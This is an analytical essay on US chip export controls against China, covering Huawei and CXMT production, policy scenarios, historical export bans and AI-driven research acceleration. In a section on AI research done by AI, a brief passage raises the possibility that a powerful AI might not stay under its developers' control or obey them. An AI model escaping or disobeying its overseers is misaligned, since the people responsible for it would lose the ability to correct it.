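China's largest memory maker, CXMT, is still learning to make high-bandwidth memory. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026), drawing on Reuters' sources, reported that 20 to 30 per cent of its HBM3E, a recent generation of this memory, is usable, compared with about 70 per cent at the Korean market leader, SK Hynix. In tests, it performed closer to SK Hynix's previous generation. CXMT planned to begin limited production by the end of 2026, and EconoTimes' *CXMT Starts Limited HBM3E Production* reported in December that it had started.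 In late November, *China's memory giants have a record year* (Downing, 2026) noted that no Chinese company was yet making high-bandwidth memory in volume. Huawei was shipping its own but had not named the supplier.

Huawei has designed around the shortage of high-bandwidth memory. One version of the 950, the 950PR, uses slower memory that CXMT can make in quantity. This version suits the stage in which a model processes a question, which takes a lot of calculation but relatively little movement of data. Huawei reserves high-bandwidth memory for the 950DT, which is better at generating the answer.

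Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 shows how much Huawei still relies on foreign memory. Of the 1.5 million chips, 750,000 are 950PRs. Another 430,000 are 910Cs that use stockpiled Samsung memory or memory smuggled in 2025, and 80,000 are 950DTs with smuggled memory. Chinese high-bandwidth memory is enough for only about 240,000.

The shortage has also raised prices. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026), Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan, or about $37,000, for a 950DT in September, up 20 to 50 per cent from two months earlier. Epoch AI had assumed a price of $20,000, at which Nvidia's B300 offers 3.4 times as much compute per dollar as the 950DT. At $37,000, it offers more than six times as much. Chinese customers can't legally buy a B300, so some will pay Huawei's higher price, but the same budget now buys them much less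 compute.

### McGuire's forecast, a year later

The best-known estimate of Huawei's output is in McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which the Council on Foreign Relations published in December 2025. He calculated that Huawei would produce about 5 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025, 4 per cent in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. McGuire was arguing for keeping the controls, but his percentages come from a high case in which Huawei makes twice as many chips as the most generous public estimates suggested.

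McGuire multiplied the number of chips by their advertised performance. He assumed Nvidia would make 4.5 million chips in 2025 and increase production by half each year. Each new model would make up 20 per cent of production in its first year and 80 per cent in its second. In his high case, Huawei's production grows from 800,000 chips to four million in two years. Huawei's share still falls because Nvidia also makes more chips and improves them much faster. He expected Nvidia's best chip to be 17 times as powerful as Huawei's by the second half of 2027, up from five times in 2025.

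Epoch AI's later estimates allow a partial check:

| | McGuire, median case | McGuire, high case | Epoch AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei chips, 2025 | 400,000 | 800,000 | 800,000 |
| Huawei chips, 2026 | 1 million | 2 million | 1.5 million |
| Nvidia chips, 2026 | 6.75 million | 6.75 million | 5.9 million |
| Huawei's compute as a share of Nvidia's, 2026 | under 3% | about 4% | under 4% |
| Huawei chips, 2027 | 2 million | 4 million | no figure here |
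| Huawei's compute as a share of Nvidia's, 2027 | 1% | about 2% | no figure here |

Huawei made far more chips than most people expected. The Commerce Department said China would make only 200,000 in 2025, a quarter of Epoch AI's later estimate. But McGuire's forecast of 4 per cent for 2026 has held up well, and even the top of Epoch AI's uncertainty range puts Huawei at only 6 per cent.

Part of the unexpected volume also relied on foreign-made components. TSMC had made nearly three million Ascend dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024, in breach of the controls, and a teardown of the 910C found memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its memory stockpile in 2026. Production in 2027 will depend on memory from CXMT and smugglers, so McGuire's high case of four million chips looks optimistic.

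His figures make China look stronger than it is, because they leave out other companies and real-world performance. He estimated that Google's AI chips would add about 34 per cent to Nvidia's 2025 total, while those of the Chinese designer Cambricon would add about 12 per cent to Huawei's. DeepSeek's researchers found that a 910C performed only 60 per cent as well as an H100 in practice. Epoch AI has described the software for Chinese chips as buggy and poorly documented, and expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for at least the next few years.

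In September 2026 Huawei presented a faster schedule for its next chips, including an architecture better suited to the low-precision arithmetic that new AI models use. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) took this into account, along with a planned sevenfold improvement over two generations, but still expected Huawei to remain about four years behind Nvidia in both chip performance and total output until 2030.

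### Evidence that the gap is narrowing

Other analysts see China catching up, mostly because they look at manufacturing rather than total compute. TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart, found that SMIC had made "incremental but meaningful" progress with N+3 (Bloomberg Government, *China's Huawei, SMIC Make Progress With Chips, Report Finds*, 2025). Its analyst Hutcheson calculated in *The Chip Insider®– Huawei announces 5nm* (2025) that Huawei would catch up with the West by 2031 if it kept gaining three months with each process generation. That forecast extrapolates from generations SMIC could reach with DUV machines to ones for which every other manufacturer uses EUV.

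Huawei says it can make more advanced chips without EUV by stacking layers of logic, a method it calls LogicFolding. In May 2026 its semiconductor chief, He Tingbo, promised 1.4-nanometre chips by 2031, according to Fortune (2026). TSMC has announced the same class for 2028. If both kept to their schedules, Huawei's lag behind TSMC would shrink from about five years to three.

However, Huawei doesn't plan to use LogicFolding in its AI chips until 2030. Nvidia reportedly plans to use the same method of stacking logic in its Feynman chips in 2028, with a much denser TSMC process. Epoch AI calculates that this would increase Nvidia's advantage in transistor density from twofold to nearly fourfold. Huawei can therefore make technical progress and still fall further behind.

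The evidence that the gap is narrowing is strongest for memory. Futurum's *Escape Velocity* forecasts that China will stop depending on foreign memory in 2027 or 2028. Zhang (2026), in *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings*, reported for the state-owned *Global Times* that CXMT's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was more than seven times its level a year earlier. Output grew much less than revenue because a worldwide memory shortage had pushed up prices, but CXMT also credited higher capacity and better yields. Most of what CXMT sold was ordinary memory. SK Hynix, Samsung and the American company Micron still took practically all of the world's revenue from high-bandwidth memory in the second quarter.

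Epoch AI projects that Nvidia's advantage in usable high-bandwidth memory will fall from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028 as Chinese production expands, while its advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory will grow from nearly threefold to ninefold. Multiplying the two shows that Nvidia's lead in computing power over chips that use Chinese high-bandwidth memory would only halve, from roughly 200 to 1 in 2026 to 100 to 1 in 2028.

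Smuggling more memory wouldn't narrow the gap with Nvidia much. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as China produced in 2028, it would still make only about 11 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia.

China could therefore become self-sufficient in memory years before it matches American computing power. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar contrast across the AI industry, rating China as level with the G7 countries and their partners in AI models and ahead in energy, but the G7 side as dominant in semiconductors.

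### Two policies and two rates of Chinese growth

Chinese companies also own, smuggle and rent foreign chips, so estimates of yearly chip output don't measure how much compute those companies can use. Rhodium Group's December 2026 projections count all of these chips on the Chinese side, so their gaps are much smaller than the 25 to 1 ratio between Nvidia's and Huawei's output.

Rhodium Group considered two policies. Under a transactional policy, President Trump lets Chinese companies rent American AI compute through the large American cloud companies. Under strict enforcement, Washington restricts remote access, stops smuggling and withdraws the licences for H200 sales. Both policies require the government to close the existing workarounds first, since supervised rentals make little sense if Chinese firms can get the same chips without supervision.

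| | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if Chinese production grows slowly | Gap in 2030 if it grows fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional policy | 7 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Strict enforcement | 12 to 1 | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |
| Lead added by strictness | 6 months | 11 months | 4 months |

The last row converts the gaps into months, assuming that the compute used for frontier training grows fourfold a year. In 2030, for example, strict enforcement multiplies the gap by 17/5 on the slow path, which adds ln 3.4 / ln 4, or 0.88 years, to the American lead. The six months for 2027 come from Rhodium Group's statement that strict enforcement would double the gap from sixfold to twelvefold. Compared with the sevenfold gap under the transactional policy, the gain is just under five months. If Chinese laboratories got every new method as soon as American ones did, all these leads would be about half as long.

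Strict enforcement cuts China's compute in 2030 by about the same amount on both paths, from 20 to 6 per cent of the American total on the slow path and from 33 to 20 per cent on the fast path. The loss matters more on the slow path, where China has little other compute.

The controls lose value only if China's chip production grows fast. If it grows slowly, the lead from strict controls nearly doubles between 2027 and 2030, making the controls more valuable. If it grows fast, the lead shrinks by about a third. The common claim that the controls are bound to wear off within a few years assumes fast growth.

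The evidence from 2026 fits the slow path better. CXMT's yields are low, Huawei is using up its stockpile and SMIC is still years away from EUV. But an industry that nearly doubles its output of AI chips in a year can surprise forecasters, as Huawei did in 2025. A jump in CXMT's yield from 25 to 70 per cent would nearly triple its usable memory without any new factories.

The projections also assume that Washington chooses a policy and keeps to it. Rhodium Group thought a muddled course between the strict and transactional policies was more likely, because of fears of Chinese retaliation and shifting influence in the White House. It combined each policy with both the slow and fast paths for Chinese production. If the strict policy caused China to move from the slow path to the fast one, the gap in 2030 would be 5 to 1, the same as under the transactional policy on the slow path.

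### Fixed limits and moving limits

How quickly a control loses its effect also depends on which chips it bans. The October 2022 rule set its limit at the performance of Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020. A fixed limit like this stops working first for the weakest chips it covers. Once Chinese factories can make a chip as good as the A100, banning the A100 costs Nvidia sales but no longer holds China back. Huawei's 910C has already passed that level. The ban still matters for better chips that China can't yet make.

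Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, found that the performance of Nvidia's data-centre chips on 16-bit arithmetic, a format common in AI, had doubled every 1.43 years, or grown about 62 per cent a year. If the export limit stays fixed, the best chip Nvidia may sell to China falls further behind its best chip overall at the same rate. The rule therefore becomes stricter every year, but it also catches more ordinary products, so companies press the government to relax it.

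A moving limit could instead ban any chip less than, say, two generations behind the best American one. Each new Nvidia chip would renew the control by raising the standard that China has to match, and old chips that China could make for itself would drop off the list. The drawback is that China could buy better chips every year, so the gap between those chips and the best American ones would stay constant rather than grow as it does under a fixed limit.

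A single U.S. change to the export limit can close more of the performance gap than several years of Chinese engineering, as the H200 decision shows. The H200 has nine times as much processing power as the earlier limits allowed, according to McGuire. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculated that the proposed rule changes could cut the performance gap between uncontrolled and controlled chips from 23.6 to 3.54. At Nvidia's usual pace of improvement, the gap would take almost four years to grow back if the new limit stayed fixed.

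The new limit will also become outdated. Under its 2025 roadmap, Huawei would not pass the H200 until it released the Ascend 960 in late 2027, and the faster schedule may bring that forward. Until then, an H200 licence gives China a chip it can't make itself. After that, the licence would mainly help China get more chips, since Huawei may have a better one but not enough of them. McGuire calculated that until 2028 or 2029, three million H200s would provide more computing power than China's own factories could produce in a year.

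The ban on EUV machines denies China a particular technology rather than everything above a level of performance, so better American chips do not directly renew its effect. If Chinese engineers build an EUV machine that works reliably in a factory, the ban loses most of its force, although ASML's newer machines would still be better.

### What earlier export bans achieved

Economic historians have often argued that export bans can't keep a technology gap open for long. Their standard example is Britain, which banned exports of textile machinery from the 1770s and forbade skilled workers to emigrate. Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English cotton mill, left for America in 1789. By the end of 1790 he had a water-powered spinning mill running in Rhode Island, built largely from memory. William Cockerill, another British mechanic, was building textile machines in what is now Belgium by 1799.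 David Jeremy's *Damming the Flood* (1977) found that the British laws largely failed to stop the outflow of workers and machines. Parliament repealed the ban on emigration in 1824 and the one on machinery in 1843.

The reasons for that failure apply to chips too. People take their knowledge with them when they move, and Reuters reported that former ASML engineers had helped build the EUV prototype in Shenzhen. A ban raises prices, which makes smuggling more profitable. And an engineer who knows that a method works can avoid many of the inventor's dead ends.

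History is a weaker guide to how long a gap will last. Richard Arkwright patented his spinning machine in 1769, and America took about two decades to get a successful copy running. The Soviet Union never caught up in microelectronics, although its spies and engineers obtained and copied many Western chips. In *Chip War* (2022), the historian Chris Miller argued that copying kept Soviet industry behind, because the leading chips had improved by the time each copy worked.

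Nvidia's pace creates the same problem for Huawei, whose 2026 flagship is only half as fast as an American chip from 2022. But China has a huge civilian market for phones, computers and ordinary memory chips, which the Soviet Union lacked. Those sales pay for factories and give Chinese chipmakers experience that Soviet chipmakers, who worked mainly for the military, could not get.

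## Whether the controls speed up China's self-sufficiency

The value of strict controls in 2030 depends mostly on how fast Chinese chip production grows, and the controls may affect that growth. A ban on Nvidia's chips protects every Chinese company that makes a rival product from competition. If this protection lets China supply itself sooner, the controls will lose their value faster, and the United States might eventually be worse off than if it had never imposed them.

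### How a ban helps Chinese chipmakers

A chipmaker needs customers before it can improve. A Chinese laboratory that could buy from Nvidia had little reason to choose Huawei, whose chips were slower and harder to program. A ban gives Huawei customers it didn't have to win from Nvidia. Chinese companies have been moving more of their spending on AI chips from Nvidia to domestic suppliers, as Li reported in *China's AI chip buyers turn from Nvidia to local suppliers* (2026).

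The new orders pay for factories and engineers, and they also bring feedback from users. Chinese chips have a reputation for buggy software, which improves mainly when users run into bugs and complain. The state also has a motive to add money. After the October 2022 controls, according to *High Technology Competition*, Chinese state media declared a campaign for "technology self-reliance", and a new national chip fund reportedly raised more than $47 billion.

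The same thing can happen with chipmaking tools. A chipmaker that can buy a proven American machine won't risk its production line on an untested Chinese one, but if it can't get the American machine, it may have to test the Chinese one. *The Chip War with China Is Failing* (2026), a commentary from Foreign Policy In Focus, cites a February 2026 analysis in the journal *American Affairs* which found that China's equipment makers had matured more than would have seemed plausible a few years earlier.

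How much extra customers help Huawei depends on what limits its production. In 2026 it seems to have had more customers than chips, because it was short of high-bandwidth memory. More orders would not have increased its output that year. They would have raised prices, and Huawei could have invested the extra profit, but such investments take years to pay off. Demand will matter more if the memory maker CXMT solves its yield problems, because Huawei might then have chips that Chinese companies would buy only if they couldn't get Nvidia's.

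### Jensen Huang's version

Nvidia's Jensen Huang argued at length against the controls in an April 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Jensen Huang*). He said that forcing Nvidia out of China had "accelerated their chip industry" and made Chinese AI developers concentrate on Chinese chip designs. As evidence, he pointed out that Huawei had just had a record year, several Chinese chip companies had gone public, and Nvidia had lost its very large share of the market.

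He also argued that a computing platform is hard to win back once lost. "We are not a car," he said. A driver can easily change brands, but a programmer who changes chips may have to rewrite and retune a lot of code. Most AI developers use CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips. Huang compared it to x86, the design behind most personal computers, and Arm, the design in nearly all phones, which rivals have found very hard to replace. Developers write software for the most widely used chips, which leads more people to buy them.

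Huang said that half of the world's AI developers are in China. If they spend years writing software for Huawei's chips, the same process will start to favour Huawei. He was especially worried about China's open-weight models. He argued that if they came to run best on Chinese chips, countries in Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia that adopted the models would want the chips too.

If Huang is right about platforms, the ban does more damage than bringing China's self-sufficiency forward by some months, because customers might not come back even if Washington later lifted it. Huang added, however, that it was "not too late".

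Dwarkesh Patel replied that Tesla and Apple had sold excellent cars and phones in China for years without stopping Chinese companies from building strong rivals. He added that Anthropic runs its models on chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon. Huang agreed that using several kinds of chip was possible but said it took a lot of work. The biggest developers can afford that work, though, and they buy most of the chips. By Patel's figure, five customers account for 60 per cent of Nvidia's revenue. Lock-in is probably strongest among universities and small companies, which matter less for who reaches the frontier first.

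Huang also said that Chinese companies would choose Nvidia because its chips were better, and that withholding chips achieved little because China already had plenty of compute. Patel asked how both could be true. Huang answered that people without a better choice take the only one they have. That explains why Huawei's sales are rising, but it doesn't show that the controls are harmless to Chinese AI, because a laboratory that has to use worse chips, and can't get enough of them, progresses more slowly than it would have with Nvidia's.

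Prices in China's unofficial market offer a rough test of the lock-in claim. At the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). That is more than 750,000 yuan per chip, including a share of the server. Huawei was quoting about 250,000 yuan for a 950DT, which does roughly half as many calculations per second. Even allowing for the server and the H200's faster memory, some buyers seem willing to pay extra to stay with Nvidia's software. This supports Huang's claim that buyers tend to stay with a platform they already use, and suggests that four years of controls haven't ended the preference for Nvidia.

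Huang has an obvious interest in selling chips to China, so his figures for Chinese capacity deserve some suspicion, though the argument doesn't depend on him. He told Patel that Huawei had shipped "millions" of chips, while Epoch AI's estimate for 2025 is about 800,000.

### What China was doing before the controls

Beijing wanted its own chip industry long before October 2022. It set up its first national chip fund in 2014, with 139 billion yuan. A year later, the industrial plan *Made in China 2025* set a goal of making 70 per cent of core components and basic materials at home by 2025. A second chip fund followed in 2019 with 204 billion yuan. The third, set up in 2024 with 344 billion yuan ($47 billion), is often cited as a response to the controls.

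The second fund was about 1.5 times as large as the first, and the third was 1.7 times as large as the second. If the third had also been only 1.5 times as large as the one before it, it would have had about 300 billion yuan, or 13 per cent less than it got. On this crude measure, the controls of 2022 added a little to an already steep trend. The comparison isn't clean, because fear of sanctions may have enlarged the second fund as well. Washington had cut off the telecoms company ZTE for several months in 2018 and blacklisted Huawei in May 2019.

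China built its solar industry without foreign export controls pushing it to become self-sufficient. In the 2000s Chinese companies bought much of their production equipment from Europe and the United States. By 2022, according to the International Energy Agency, China had more than 80 per cent of the world's capacity at every stage of making solar panels and was home to the ten largest suppliers of the equipment. Subsidies, a large home market and fierce competition were enough to drive this growth, and access to foreign machines made it easier to start.

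Solar companies could spend their revenue on the best machines in the world, but SMIC can't buy an EUV machine however much money Huawei's customers bring in. Equipment controls therefore block the fastest way to turn guaranteed demand into better chips. The remaining option is to pay Chinese toolmakers to develop their own machines, which takes much longer.

The acceleration argument is therefore strongest against a policy that bans chip exports but allows exports of the tools to make them. American policy has restricted only some of those tools. China can't buy EUV machines, but it has bought many DUV ones.

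### Beijing's refusal of the H200

If denying China chips speeds up its self-sufficiency, selling it chips should slow that down. The United States tried selling in 2026, when it let ten Chinese companies buy the H200, but Beijing allowed only a small number of the chips into the country.

In mid-July, months after the licensing rule took effect, the American export-control chief Jeffrey Kessler told Congress there had been "minimal exports" of H200s (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). By then, Chinese officials had begun to allow some purchases. Analysts cited in Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) thought Beijing wanted to relieve a temporary training bottleneck while remaining committed to self-sufficiency. Chinese officials reportedly planned to approve fewer than 200,000 chips in total and wanted companies to use Chinese processors first for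 inference.

In August ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). US licences allowed far more, up to 100,000 chips per company, though most had to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. By early November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval for large imports. Together they had as much raw computing power as 1.2 million of Huawei's new 950s, which is not far short of the number of AI chips Huawei was expected to make that year.

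Beijing was willing to give up a lot of compute to protect demand for Chinese chips. It let in some H200s for training, where Chinese chips are weakest, and tried to reserve inference for domestic suppliers. Under such a policy, American sales help Chinese laboratories without taking many customers from Huawei. EconoTimes' *Emily Harding says US chip exports to China need closer scrutiny* (2026) quotes Harding, of the think tank CSIS, as saying that some policymakers felt misled by the claim that chip sales would hold back China's industry.

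The refusal is weaker evidence about the controls' earlier effects. Before 2022, Beijing let Chinese companies buy Nvidia's best chips freely. It may have become cautious because Washington had shown that it could cut off the supply. In that case, the controls did speed up the push for self-sufficiency, and lifting them now won't reverse it. A defender of Huang's position can therefore accept everything that happened in 2026 and still argue that imposing the controls in 2022 was a mistake.

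Chinese companies are also less keen on self-sufficiency than their government. AsiaOne reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than three million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that American rules allow. At list price, the cards total more than $35 billion. If Beijing lets the orders through, they could take far more business from Chinese chipmakers than the H200 did.

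### Attempts to isolate the effect

To measure any acceleration, researchers would have to compare Chinese chipmaking with and without the controls. Nobody can observe what would have happened without them, so the available studies measure parts of the process.

Some of the best evidence concerns the first part, the loss of American suppliers. *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, examined what American companies did once their Chinese customers became subject to export controls. The companies cut ties with those customers, as the law required, but they also became less likely to take on other Chinese firms as customers. They probably feared getting into trouble if an untargeted customer passed goods on to a targeted one. More Chinese companies therefore had to look for new suppliers than Washington had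 intended. The study doesn't establish that the new suppliers were Chinese, or that they improved as a result.

Trade figures suggest that many of them were not Chinese. A European Commission study, described in Klement (2026), *The impact of the US-China chip ban on third parties*, found that American chip exports to China fell by 22 to 36 per cent after the restrictions began and that other countries filled much of the gap. Klement concludes that the bans failed, because China's share of the world semiconductor industry still rose by 18 per cent between 2017 and 2023. But that period ends only a year after the October 2022 controls, and the figure includes all chips, most of which the controls don't restrict.

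In September 2026, Hale (2026), in *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'*, reported on research that reached a stronger conclusion, that the restrictions had benefited Chinese companies. The controls quite plausibly showed Chinese firms where they were vulnerable and gave them a reason to find domestic suppliers. But a supply chain can have fewer chokepoints and still produce worse chips. Huawei's move from Samsung's memory to its own, for example, makes the company less vulnerable but doesn't give it more memory than it could have bought on an open market.

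Another approach is game theory, which treats the controls and China's response as choices that depend on each other. Yoon, Oh and colleagues (2026) studied the problem in *Export Controls and Strategic Adaptation in Global Supply Chains*. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites their paper in a survey of ways to govern AI chips.

A simpler game shows why expectations matter. Suppose building an independent chip industry costs Beijing 20 units, and losing access to foreign chips without one costs it 100. If Beijing thinks the chance of being cut off is *p*, the expected cost of dependence is 100*p*, so it should build the industry whenever *p* is above 20 per cent. Selling chips today changes that decision only if it convinces Beijing that the chance of a future cut-off has fallen below 20 per cent.

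Washington would find that hard to do. It has changed its rules repeatedly since 2022, and it can withdraw any licence it grants. Rhodium Group has observed that some supporters of chip sales also want China to be dependent so that the United States can use this as leverage. Those arguments are public, and they give Beijing a good reason to avoid dependence.

In the game, Beijing makes one decision and gets either a full chip industry or none. In reality, it can spend a little more or less each year, so a credible offer of chips might still slow its push for self-sufficiency slightly.

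### When the net delay turns negative

The controls delay Chinese AI by denying it compute, and they may speed it up by strengthening Chinese chipmakers. The net effect in any year is:

net delay = initial delay − acceleration caused

The "initial delay" is how far the controls would set China back if Chinese production didn't respond to them. It can grow over time, since denied imports can matter more in later years. Once the controls have sped up Chinese production by more than the initial delay, China is ahead of where it would have been without them.

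This example uses Rhodium Group's projections for strict enforcement and for the transactional policy. Suppose that China's chip industry would follow the slow path under the transactional policy. If strict enforcement had no effect on Chinese production, it would add 4.7 months to the American lead in 2027 and 10.6 months in 2030, so the added lead would grow by about 2.0 months a year.

Now suppose that strictness alone pushes China from the slow path to the fast one. By 2030 this would shrink the compute gap under strict enforcement from 17 to 1 to 5 to 1, which also amounts to 10.6 months. Starting from zero in 2027, the acceleration would grow by about 3.5 months a year. After *t* years:

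net delay in months = 4.7 + 2.0*t* − 3.5*t*

This reaches zero after about three years, in 2030, and is negative from then on. The result changes a great deal if the controls cause only part of the faster growth:

| Share of the faster growth that the controls cause | Net delay in 2030 | Net delay turns negative |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11 months | Never |
| Half | 5 months | Never |
| Three-quarters | 3 months | About 2034 |
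| All | None | Just after 2030 |

The net delay turns negative only if the controls cause more than about 56 per cent of the difference between the slow and fast paths. Below that share, the initial delay grows faster than the acceleration. These dates assume that the trends of 2027 to 2030 continue in a straight line, so "never" is too strong and 2034 is a rough guess. They don't depend on how quickly frontier training runs grow, because the same rate converts both the delay and the acceleration into months.

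Nobody has measured the share. Memory yields and the lack of EUV machines limit Chinese production more than a shortage of customers does. Beijing was also spending heavily before the controls, and it turned away American chips when they were available. This evidence suggests the share is well under half, at least for controls tightened now. If so, strict enforcement still gives the United States a longer lead in 2030 than the transactional policy would.

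The share could be higher for the controls as a whole, since the shock of the 2022 controls may have changed Beijing's plans more than any later rule. Even then, the controls would have lengthened the American lead for several years before they began to shorten it. *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* (Wessner, 2026) argues that controls can delay China but can't secure lasting American leadership, and recommends combining targeted restrictions with sustained investment in American innovation.

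### Selling chips while restricting tools

In early 2025, Ben Thompson proposed selling China chips but restricting the tools for making them, to avoid speeding up China's self-sufficiency. Chinese labs would keep buying from Nvidia and writing software for CUDA, Huawei would lose its captive customers, and SMIC would lack the machines to catch up. China would also still have an interest in the safety of TSMC's factories in Taiwan.

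The proposal makes most sense if powerful AI is far away. A chip sold in 2026 will be of little use at the frontier by the early 2030s, but a lithography machine sold that year could still be making new chips. Over ten years or more, withholding the machine matters much more than withholding the chip.

Over a few years, access to imported chips matters more than slowing China's own production. Without the controls, Chinese companies could import far more computing power than their own factories can make, and could buy Blackwell chips as well as H200s. The United States would lose much of its compute lead at once, in return for slower Chinese production later.

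Thompson's plan looks less attractive now than it did in early 2025. It depends on Chinese companies buying American chips instead of Chinese ones, and Beijing showed in 2026 that it will ration imports to prevent that. It would presumably import the chips it needed most and keep the rest of the market for Huawei. The plan might still have worked in 2021, before Chinese officials had seen a cut-off.

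Washington can tighten the controls on chipmaking tools whether or not it sells chips to China. ChinaTalk's *Notes on Jensen v Dwarkesh*, a response to Huang's interview, calls the Chinese chip industry's dependence on foreign tools the most important lever the United States has. It argues that without tools the United States could control, Chinese companies couldn't make even the few AI chips they make today. Yet by April 2026 the second Trump administration had done little about the tool controls. It had raised the idea of controlling the components of chipmaking machines in July 2025, and it suspended its rule on the affiliates of blacklisted companies after Beijing threatened supplies of rare earths, metals used in many electronic products and supplied mostly by China.

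Tool controls also need allies more than chip controls do, because Dutch and Japanese companies make many of the important machines. After the United States restricted its own sales, exports of chipmaking equipment from the European Union, Japan and Singapore rose. *Export controls work differently when trading partners act together* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports an estimate by the economists Fan, Handley and Limão that controls coordinated among several countries reduce the target's imports of controlled goods substantially more than American controls alone.

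The MATCH Act, a bill in Congress, is meant to address this by applying tool controls to the whole of China instead of to named companies, and by covering the servicing of machines that Chinese factories already own. If allies did not adopt similar rules by a deadline, Washington would apply its own rules to their companies' exports. China could retaliate by restricting rare earths again. ChinaTalk argues that retaliation would be less likely to work against a law, because the president could tell Xi Jinping that the decision was not up to him.

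## Why a temporary lead could have lasting effects

Rhodium Group projects that strict controls would add between four and eleven months to the American lead in 2030. That might be worth very little if Chinese laboratories simply do in 2031 what American ones did in 2030, because the United States would have made large sacrifices for a short head start. People who value the lead more highly think the United States could use it to make changes that China can't reverse by catching up. They usually have in mind AI that builds better AI, weapons that China can't yet counter, or rules and trading relationships that form while the United States is ahead.

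### Anthropic's scenarios for 2028

*2028*, a policy paper Anthropic published in May 2026, includes all of these ideas. Anthropic expects AI to amount to a "country of geniuses in a data center" by 2028, and describes two ways the contest with China might stand by then. In the first, Washington tightens the chip controls and stops Chinese companies from distilling American models. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and China doesn't match the American models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030. In the second, Washington leaves the loopholes open and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China makes up the difference by adopting AI faster at home and selling it more cheaply abroad.

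Anthropic wrote only that a lead of 12 to 24 months "may be possible", and that the opportunity to secure it might not last. The lower half of that range seems realistic given the compute figures. Anthropic cited an estimate that tighter controls would leave the United States with roughly 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. With frontier training compute growing fivefold a year, an elevenfold gap gives a lead of 18 months if no American methods reach China, and 11 months if all of them do immediately. A 24-month lead would require a 25-fold gap even if no methods leaked. Chip controls alone would therefore probably not be enough, which is consistent with Anthropic also calling for action against distillation.

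### AI research done by AI

Anthropic thinks a lead could last mainly because more chips speed up research, which produces AI systems that are better at doing research, and those systems speed it up again.

A loop like this can make a short lead very valuable for a while, even if the lead doesn't get longer. Suppose a Chinese laboratory goes through the same stages as an American one, always seven months later. As both speed up, the lead remains seven months, but those months contain more progress. At twice the old pace, they contain as much as 14 months did before, and at ten times the old pace, as much as nearly six years did. If progress later slows down because laboratories run short of chips or good ideas, the Chinese laboratory catches up in ability, so the leader would have to use its advantage before then.

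The lead grows only if the American loop runs faster than the Chinese one. A larger supply of chips could make it faster, but the laboratory would still have to prevent the distillation of its best models and protect their weights from theft, which could wipe out the lead in a day. The people in charge also have to stay in control of what they build. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asked why anyone should assume that an AI powerful enough to settle the contest would still obey the United States.

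The loop also has to sustain itself. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divided it into three steps. Better AI provides more research labour, more labour increases the total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. Weakness at any step weakens the whole loop. If, for illustration, each improvement in AI leads to another 0.8 times as large, the improvements shrink towards zero and add up to 1/(1 − 0.8), or five times the first one. If each is 1.2 times as large as the last, they keep growing until a shortage of something else, such as electricity, stops them.

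Chips matter most at the second step, because AI researchers, like human ones, have to test their ideas. This complicates the case for the controls. If experiments are a severe bottleneck, China's chip shortage slows its research a great deal, but American laboratories can't make explosive progress either. If AI researchers need few experiments, progress could explode on the chips American laboratories already have, and a Chinese laboratory with a tenth as many might follow some months later. The controls would probably lengthen the lead most between those extremes, where a shortage of chips slows the loop without stopping it.

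### How fast AI research was accelerating in late 2026

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found for the evaluator METR that the length of task that models complete half the time, measured in skilled people's working time, doubles about every 3.6 months. On METR's new, harder tasks, the best public models had reached as much as 27 hours. At that rate, a lead of a few months already means a large difference in what the two sides' models can do:

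| Lead | How many times longer the leader's tasks are | Follower's task length when the leader manages 27 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2.2 | 12 hours |
| 7 months | 3.8 | 7 hours |
| 12 months | 10 | 2.7 hours |
| 24 months | 100 | 16 minutes |

These figures assume that the follower takes the same path some months later. They also apply only to tasks whose answers are easy to check, which excludes much of AI research. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The choice of a research direction is also hard to check, since it can take months to find out whether it was good. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically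 and so train models more easily.

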